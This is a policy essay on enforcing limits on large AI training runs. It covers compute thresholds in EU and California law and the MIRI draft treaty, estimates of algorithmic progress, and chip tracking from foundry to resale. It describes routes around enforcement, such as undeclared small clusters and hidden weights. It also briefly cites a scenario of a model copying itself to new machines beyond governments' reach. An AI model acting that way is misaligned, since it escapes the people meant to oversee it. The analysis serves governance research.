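# Mass surveillance and the enforcement of limits on training large AI models

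## What it means to restrict training, and why large training runs can be seen

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come out of training runs, long computations that occupy thousands of specialized processors. Europe and several American states now regulate the developers who carry out the largest runs, and some researchers want governments to forbid runs above a certain size. To stop someone from training a model it judged too dangerous, a government would have to find the computation before it finished. If a dangerous run needs a building full of machines, the government can watch such buildings and leave people alone. But watching buildings would not be enough if the run fit in a spare room, and critics fear that enforcement would then turn into mass surveillance, the routine observation of a whole population.

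### Training, inference and the arithmetic of chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, the developer feeds it a vast quantity of text, images or other data, and the computer gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. After this first long run, developers usually train the model further, for example to make it follow instructions, in a stage called post-training. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

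One practical reason to intervene at training is that once a dangerous model exists, the state has to worry about every machine that can run it. A finished model is a file, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count trained models among the goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others.

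Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a task uses. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, whereas speed is measured in FLOP per second. AI chips are data-center processors built for this kind of arithmetic. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Any collection of AI chips with the same combined speed counts as one H100-equivalent.

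No chip runs at its rated speed throughout a training run, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40% utilization, a reasonable working figure, one H100 does in a year

990 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP.

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 8,000 H100-years. A developer could use 8,000 chips for a year, 32,000 for three months or 100,000 for a month. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for the three-month run would cost roughly $1 billion. Better engineering or lower-precision arithmetic can change these figures by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the factors of ten between thresholds.

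### Why compute is easier to police than data or algorithms

The three technical ingredients of an AI model are compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy and nobody can see from outside a building. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available. Their advance was a new idea, which an inspector could not have observed.

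Compute, by contrast, is physical, and no frontier developer has been able to do without it. The general performance of large models improves predictably as developers use more of it. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one data center and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop someone from getting a chip, which it can hardly do with a published method. It is quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and a regulator can count them. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. Only a small number of firms make the chips and the machines that produce them, so governments have few firms to supervise.

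Chips are easy to count, but it is harder to know how much computation they have done and for what purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the threshold rules it examined, including the European and American ones, all rely on figures supplied by developers. None had an independent technical way to check that a reported total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

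Large training runs can be detected when they use big installations. A developer might instead spread one run over many small sites joined by ordinary network links. Because of this possibility, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registration for any cluster above a set speed or memory size, as well as chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblowing.

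Sastry and colleagues propose excluding small-scale computing from government control, partly to protect privacy. They accept that this would miss some specialized models that can be dangerous with very little compute. On their account, compute governance leaves ordinary people alone because it applies only to industrial-scale computing. This approach works as long as dangerous models require computing on that scale.

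### Thresholds in law and in proposals

A training threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule can be anything from a required letter to the regulator to an outright ban.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists risk assessment, risk mitigation and incident reporting among the developer's duties.

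The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act may also apply to models that a company keeps in-house, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Crossing the threshold is not itself an offense, and a company that notifies the Commission and meets its other duties may train a model of any size.

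California's law, SB 53, is similar but sets a higher threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting,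 which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also required cloud companies to report clusters with fast internal networks that could exceed 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked.

Outright bans appear only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international control of AI. Four of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, name a threshold and would prohibit training above it. The table lists these four alongside the laws, with each threshold converted at 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP per H100-year.

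| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | H100-years | What applies above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 800 | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 8,000 | Publication and reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 8,000 | Reporting | Revoked |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 800 | Prohibition | Proposal |
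| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22 | 0.8 | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| | 10^24 | 80 | Prohibition | |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 800 | License | Proposal |
| | 10^27 | 80,000 | Prohibition | |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 800 | License | Proposal |
| | 10^27 | 80,000 | Prohibition | |

Both Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would cap the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, which is about 10,000 H100s at full rated speed. Aguirre would set the limit at 10^20 FLOP per second.

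The law's reporting duty informs the state only about companies that comply, mostly large firms with lawyers and a reputation to lose. The proposed prohibitions would have to work against people who intend to break them, and self-reported figures are nearly useless for that.

Both the figures and the duties are likely to change. In the spring of 2026, tens of models were about to pass the European threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, without getting a commitment (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer falls under them. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going further, with emergency shutdown authority over AI and a cap on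 recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). By contrast, a draft federal bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

### The MIRI agreement

The strictest plan in the table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could plausibly lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan as a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each holding a veto, and a technical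 body would coordinate inspections. Because the draft is so specific, it is a good test case for what enforcement would involve.

It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. The limit is deliberately low because, the paper argues, nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and better methods will make a run of any given size produce more capable models over time. A tighter limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24, and many people will have copies of their weights by now. The coalition could not recall those copies, but it could forbid large modifications to them.

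Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, training remains legal under supervision. The developer's government reports the run before it starts and provides the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause or ask for copies of the model during training. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ban threshold.

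Limits on total FLOP are hard to check directly, so the draft adds a limit on hardware. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition, open to inspection and continuous monitoring. The rule covers chips in one place, chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, and chips networked to work on the same task. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather all such clusters and file a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction.

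The hardware limit makes forbidden training runs slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. With the more cautious conversion used above, the times are 18 days and five years. Either way, someone with an undeclared cluster of legal size could enter the monitored band within three weeks but would need at least two years to cross the main prohibition.

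The lower limit for existing models is less well protected. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks to six months, so the owner of a cluster that doesn't have to be registered could carry out a forbidden modification of a published model within half a year. According to the paper, the chip limit may have to drop, perhaps to eight, but even a limit of 16 will be challenging to enforce.

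As well as restricting machines, the draft would ban or supervise research into more efficient training, because such research would let smaller training runs produce dangerous capabilities. It also provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a project. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Two quantities

Whether any of these prohibitions would work depends on the size of the smallest dangerous training run and whether a state could detect a run that small.

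The size of the smallest dangerous run is unknown. Scher and colleagues judged models trained with 10^22 FLOP harmless by the standards of 2025, but expected that to change if research continued. Training compute is also a worse measure of danger than it used to be, because a developer can get more out of a modest model by letting it compute longer on each question or by giving it software to use tools. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with heavy computation at inference. These figures are illustrative and not measured, but if they are even roughly right, a threshold at 10^26 would miss such a model.

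Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size below which a given measure stops working. For satellite images, they estimate it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site drawing some 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to disguise it. A site of that size completes a 10^26-FLOP run in a little under ten months, so satellites have a fair chance of detecting a run as large as the one in California's law. The MIRI limit is 10^24 FLOP, which 100 chips can reach in the same time, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. To enforce that limit, a coalition would have to find sites a hundred times smaller than satellites can reliably detect, or know where the chips had gone before anyone hid them.

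## How falling training costs shrink what must be watched

The smallest dangerous training run will probably be smaller next year than it is today. It is hard to estimate how fast it will shrink, partly because people use "the cost of training AI" for three different trends. Developers spend more on their largest runs every year, the price of computation falls, and algorithmic progress (the improvement of methods) lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Only algorithmic progress changes the number of FLOP needed for a given capability, so it has the most influence on how small a site a government must be able to find.

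### What the largest runs cost

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so the figures roughly agree, and most of the growth in compute has come from bigger budgets.

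Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

At 40% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or $700 million on the same assumptions. In Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026, the most expensive known run also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, around ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. If costs had grown steadily by 3.5 times a year, they would have risen more than sixtyfold in that time. Either growth in spending on single runs has slowed or Epoch's database lacks the most expensive recent runs, which is quite possible because it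 has cost estimates for only some models. Epoch AI's older *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

A company spends far more on compute than a single training run costs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even within research compute, final training runs took only about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, according to Denain and Wu. The rest went to things such as experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that were never released. A competitor who learns which experiments worked can skip many of those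 experiments, though three companies are too few to show how much that saves.

Large training runs are becoming more common but no harder for regulators to detect. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The largest known data center has the computing speed of 1.5 million H100s and could finish a 10^26-FLOP run in two days. Regulators will easily notice a building like that, but they will have more trouble detecting the runs that are getting smaller.

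### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing the training compute of equally capable models from different dates. If the least compute used to reach a given test score fell from 10^25 FLOP one year to 10^24 the next, methods improved tenfold. The data are poor because companies often keep their training compute secret and most tests stop being informative within a year or two, once the best models get nearly everything right.

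The simplest way to measure the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given ability is to fit a line through the models that set new lows. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft treaty, does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. It measures ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher kept only the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so. The slope of the line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute at that level. The median across levels is 16-fold. Weighting the levels by how informative he thought each was gives an average of 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

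The results for single levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and a critic in the comments argued that this spread made the method unreliable. The highest figure comes from a level that Grok-3 was the first to reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, too soon for algorithmic progress to explain the difference. Scher reran the analysis without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model the critic considered wasteful. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. He also compared two models from the Chinese Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The later one performed better with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year.

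Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b,

where k is the gain from additional compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb, log F can fall by Δb/k without any loss of capability, so compute requirements fall by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To find k, one needs models that share a recipe and differ in compute. Ho and colleagues had three such families, all generations of Meta's Llama, with four models each. These gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

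The headline figure of 6-fold a year depends on twelve models from one company. In the Llama 3.1 family, compute added less capability than in the other two families, so better methods must account for more of the overall improvement. If k is estimated from that family alone, the figure rises to 20-fold a year. Ho and colleagues could not say why that family differed.

Anson Ho has since collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). They include one from a 2024 paper on which he was also first author and a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The 2024 paper is the usual source for "3-fold a year".

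| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Frontier models, without distilled ones |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
| Scher, 2025, median | 16-fold | | Catching up, by any means |
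| Scher, 2025, overall view | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Catching up, by any means |
| Scher, 2025, weighted average | 57-fold | | Catching up, by any means |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. Ho's 2024 paper covered only pre-training, the first long run on a mass of text, so it missed the gains developers have since made through post-training. Scher wanted to know how quickly later developers catch up by any means, including distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's capability with 3% of its training compute. The larger model's compute isn't counted in the smaller one's total, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because they were interested only in the final run's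 compute. I think Scher's choice is better for enforcement, since someone breaking the rules will use any model they can get.

Recent models also look better on tests than they are. Developers train with popular benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use extra compute at inference that isn't counted as training. Scher concedes all of this. When asked for a forecast, his critic still expected the compute needed to reach one particular score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, which is close to Scher's own view.

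Lower estimates have problems too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that cluster around 3-fold or 4-fold a year. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because one is the 2024 pre-training figure, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the price of running models, which is a different quantity. Ho also reports a criticism of his own 2024 paper that he calls potentially devastating. Parker Whitfill pointed out that the paper wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could make the true rate much faster or as much as nine times slower.

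The hardest problem is that some improvements help large runs more than small ones. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older network design, the LSTM, to get the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer is more than 20,000-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. On this account, much of the progress that researchers measured as a steady flow of new ideas came from a few old ideas that helped more as runs grew. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of 10^23. Better data probably explains much of the progress as well.

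Ho's best guess is that training costs fall 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. That seems a fair summary of a weak literature. The slow case below assumes a 3-fold fall each year, and the fast case assumes a 60-fold fall.

### The erosion calculation

Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP of training today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

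C(t) = C0 / g^t,

and the time until it fits within a smaller budget C is t = ln(C0/C) / ln g.

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared, do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP run must fall 500-fold before the run can fit on them. The table shows how long the necessary fall would take for this and other clusters, each running for one year.

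| Cluster | FLOP in a year | Required fall | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8-fold | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 H100s | 1.25 × 10^24 | 80-fold | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 500-fold | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 H100 | 1.25 × 10^22 | 8,000-fold | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Because training costs fall exponentially, lowering a limit gains little time. If the coalition in the MIRI draft lowered its limit from 16 chips to eight, it would have to find clusters half the size, and it would gain less than four months at g = 10 and two months at g = 60. Even in the slow case, it would gain under eight months.

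If we count from Grok-3 in February 2025 and take its compute as 10^26 FLOP, sixteen H100s could match it in a year-long run started in late 2030 at g = 3, in autumn 2027 at g = 10, or in August 2026 at g = 60. These dates may be too late, because the count should start from the first efficient run to reach a capability, and Grok-3 was an inefficient model, as the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests. The calculation shows how soon a capability can move from a training run that satellites might notice to one on hardware that fits in a cupboard. It does not imply that Grok-3's abilities are dangerous.

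The formula leaves out improvements in chips, which don't affect a limit stated in H100-equivalents but do make it cheaper to reach. For someone with a fixed budget, a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar shortens the three waits for the 500-fold fall to 4.2, 2.3 and 1.4 years. The formula also assumes a year-long run, but Epoch AI argues that there are economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months. A nine-month limit would lengthen the wait by up to three months.

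Reusing existing models matters more. Someone who starts from a published model does not pay for its pre-training, and someone who can query a stronger model can distill from it. Either shortcut may bring a capability within reach years earlier than shown in the table. But both require an existing strong model, so they help followers far more than they help anyone trying to go beyond the frontier.

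The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. If the largest savings appear only in large runs, the table is too pessimistic, because an operator with 16 chips would gain less than the average and have to wait longer. The value of g may also change. AI systems that do AI research might raise it, while a shortage of compute for large experiments might hold it down. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho thinks such shortages make a runaway acceleration less likely, but he does not rule it out.

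### Would limits on compute slow algorithmic progress?

Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a cap on compute might also slow the fall in training costs that it is meant to guard against. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by estimating from the original papers how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and 16 H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in under two hours. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model, although they may need a large cluster for a short time.

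Barnett then found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Caps may have more effect later, because the compute used to develop a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10^24 FLOP, which is also the ban threshold in the MIRI draft.

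These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at full scale, so the real need for compute was higher. But researchers under a cap would use less compute, and some would look for methods that suit small machines. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Researchers could have developed the transformer under either cap, but its full value became clear only after someone trained large models.

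As a rough illustration, suppose a cap removed half of all innovations and each contributed equally. If the compute needed for training had been falling 10-fold a year, it would instead fall by the square root of that, about 3.2-fold, and the wait before a 10^26-FLOP run fits on 16 H100s would double from 2.7 years to 5.4. That would be a real gain, but the compute needed would keep falling, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict the research as well as the machines.

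### Catching up, or a warning period

People draw opposite conclusions from these trends. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will approach the frontier and that compute thresholds will therefore fail. Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. For a well-designed run using C FLOP they take

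loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

so each further multiplication of compute removes less of the remaining error, and no amount of compute gets below 1.7. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a run with a leader who begins at the same level and increases spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). With these numbers the leader's advantage grows for a little over three years and peaks at about 0.20. It then shrinks to 0.09 by the tenth year and 0.01 by the twentieth.

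This convergence is slow. Under an older scaling law, the leader's advantage would peak only after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their model describes learning from a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models to learn from their own attempts at problems, and it isn't clear that returns diminish in the same way. The leader's advantage lasts longer for tasks with many steps, where one error spoils the result. In a contest between opponents, a tiny difference in loss might decide who wins.

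*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives more direct evidence of catching up. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the compute behind campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, targeted phishing and deepfakes, using past cases to set the scale. Most would run on a single older data-center chip or a high-end Apple desktop, and ten such data-center chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would cover them all. Lowering the thresholds would not help, because the ordinary uses he examined, such as spam detection and protein structure prediction, needed more compute than the harmful campaigns did. His work concerns running small models, and harms well short of catastrophe. For harms of this kind, it is too late to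 control compute, though he grants that models of this size may not yet be good enough for every campaign.

The more hopeful conclusion is that the best-funded developers will reach any dangerous capability first, in large runs that a government can see, giving it a warning period before smaller actors follow. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which rules can focus on a few large organizations. Under the erosion formula with g = 10, a 16-chip cluster could not reach a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP until 2.7 years later.

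Observed lags are shorter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, trailed closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. But companies with plenty of chips train these models and then give them away, so the lags show how soon the public can use a capability if nobody restricts publication. They are weak evidence of how soon someone with 16 chips could train a model with that capability from scratch. Controlling publication might therefore give a government years to prepare instead of months.

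A ban could undermine the warning argument, which assumes that a developer the authorities can see will be the first to build a dangerous model. If a treaty stopped all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, no large developer would build the model that reveals the danger, and a hidden project might be the first to do so. That project would have no frontier model to copy and would get there later than a frontier company would have, but the authorities would have no warning.

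It also matters whether a danger depends on the gap between models or on an absolute level of ability. Defenders with better models than attackers can use them to repair software, so a steady gap helps considerably against hacking. A lead at the frontier is much less reassuring if the danger is a model that can design a pathogen.

The most useful evidence would come from trying to reproduce last year's frontier abilities on a few dozen chips, with and without a stronger model's output. If small teams succeeded without that output, thresholds would fail roughly on the schedule in the table. If they succeeded only by distilling a stronger model, controlling large models would hold back small ones too. Researchers could also repeat the experiments on scale-dependent gains at compute well above 10^18 FLOP, and track the lag in specific dangerous skills over several years. The idea of a warning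 period would gain support if the lag stayed at six months or grew, and lose it if the lag shrank toward zero.

Both views assume that training compute remains a good guide to capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that compute was becoming a weaker guide because developers were running short of training text and turning to reasoning at inference. Training runs have kept growing since then, but his point about regulation has held up. On Epoch AI's capability index, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If progress comes from several sources, Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier, and a regulator can no longer rely on watching only a few.

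### Once a dangerous model exists

If the state fails to prevent a training run, it faces a much harder task. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, so a cluster small enough to escape registration under the MIRI draft could already hold such a model.

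If a ban works, governments can let people run existing models freely, because none of them is dangerous. Once a dangerous model appears, they would have to monitor inference. Barnett describes two ways to do this, which are looking for forbidden uses, such as weapons development, and checking that chips run only approved models. Either would have to cover every cluster capable of running the model, including those in small firms and university departments. He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause a catastrophe, if it can substantially help build a model that does, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that automates AI research would qualify. It would also speed up algorithmic progress without any large training run, which would make the threshold less effective by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

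Nobody can prove to a suspicious rival that a model has been deleted, so deleting it would not solve the problem. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save more copies along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and a dishonest developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks the authorities would at least have to monitor the developer's inference and watch for theft of the weights, which might already have been stolen.

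If only a few people have a model's weights, the police may be able to stop them from spreading further, though they could never be sure they had succeeded. Once the weights are published and thousands of people have downloaded them, they can't be recalled. The extreme case is a model that can find its own computing power and copy itself to new machines. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and he doubts that even those measures would be enough.

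He sorts fifteen ways in which governments could lose their ability to restrain AI by how far they could recover from each.

| Reversibility | Losses, according to Barnett |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a dangerous model; release of a dangerous model; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; social dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
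| Reversible | Subversion of hardware monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

These ratings are judgments, and Barnett, who works at MIRI, favors keeping the option of a halt open. The top row is still hard to dispute, because everything in it is information that people can copy. His political entries are more open to argument, because a government can quickly reverse its refusal to admit inspectors but may not want to until there is a catastrophe.

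A state can in principle find and collect AI chips, but this gets harder as the number of owners rises. For now, relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power, though the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Because no one can say in advance how much dispersal is too much, Barnett advises governments to start tracking chips before deciding whether to restrict anything.

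## Tracking AI chips from factory to data center

Chip tracking means keeping a continuous record of who holds each chip, and where, from manufacture to destruction. A government that took Barnett's advice would begin at the factories, because few companies can make AI chips. After leaving the factory, a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor, a data center and a second-hand dealer.

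Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centers. A developer can spread a training run over many buildings, and a hidden building may never be found, but the chips all come from the same few plants. This argument is convincing for new chips, but somebody still has to locate the millions that companies have already sold.

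### From silicon to scrap

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates almost all of the world's advanced logic chips. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The foundry knows how many wafers it started and how many working processors came off them, so tracking could begin there. A dishonest foundry could report good processors as defective. To catch this, an inspector would compare the reported yields with those of similar products and watch workers destroy the rejects.

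To be of much use for AI, a processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Three firms produce this memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates the packaging process that joins memory and processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Memory sales provide a check on the foundry's figures. An H100 carries five stacks, so 10,000 undeclared H100s would need 50,000 stacks, which should show up in the memory makers' sales.

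After packaging and testing, each chip has a serial number. Recent Nvidia data-center chips also hold a secret cryptographic key that a chip can use to prove its identity. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into machines, usually eight in each, and sell the machines to cloud companies, laboratories and dealers.

| Step | Who could record it | What the record proves | How chips leave the record |
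|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC | How many working processors exist | False reports of defects; a foundry outside the system |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and the memory makers | That a finished chip with this serial number exists | Packaging at an unmonitored plant |
| Sale | Nvidia, server makers, distributors | Who bought the chip | Shell companies; theft or diversion in transit |
| Installation | Data center operator, inspectors | That the chip was in this building on this day | Removal after the inspection |
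| Resale | Buyer and seller | Who holds the chip now | Unreported sales |
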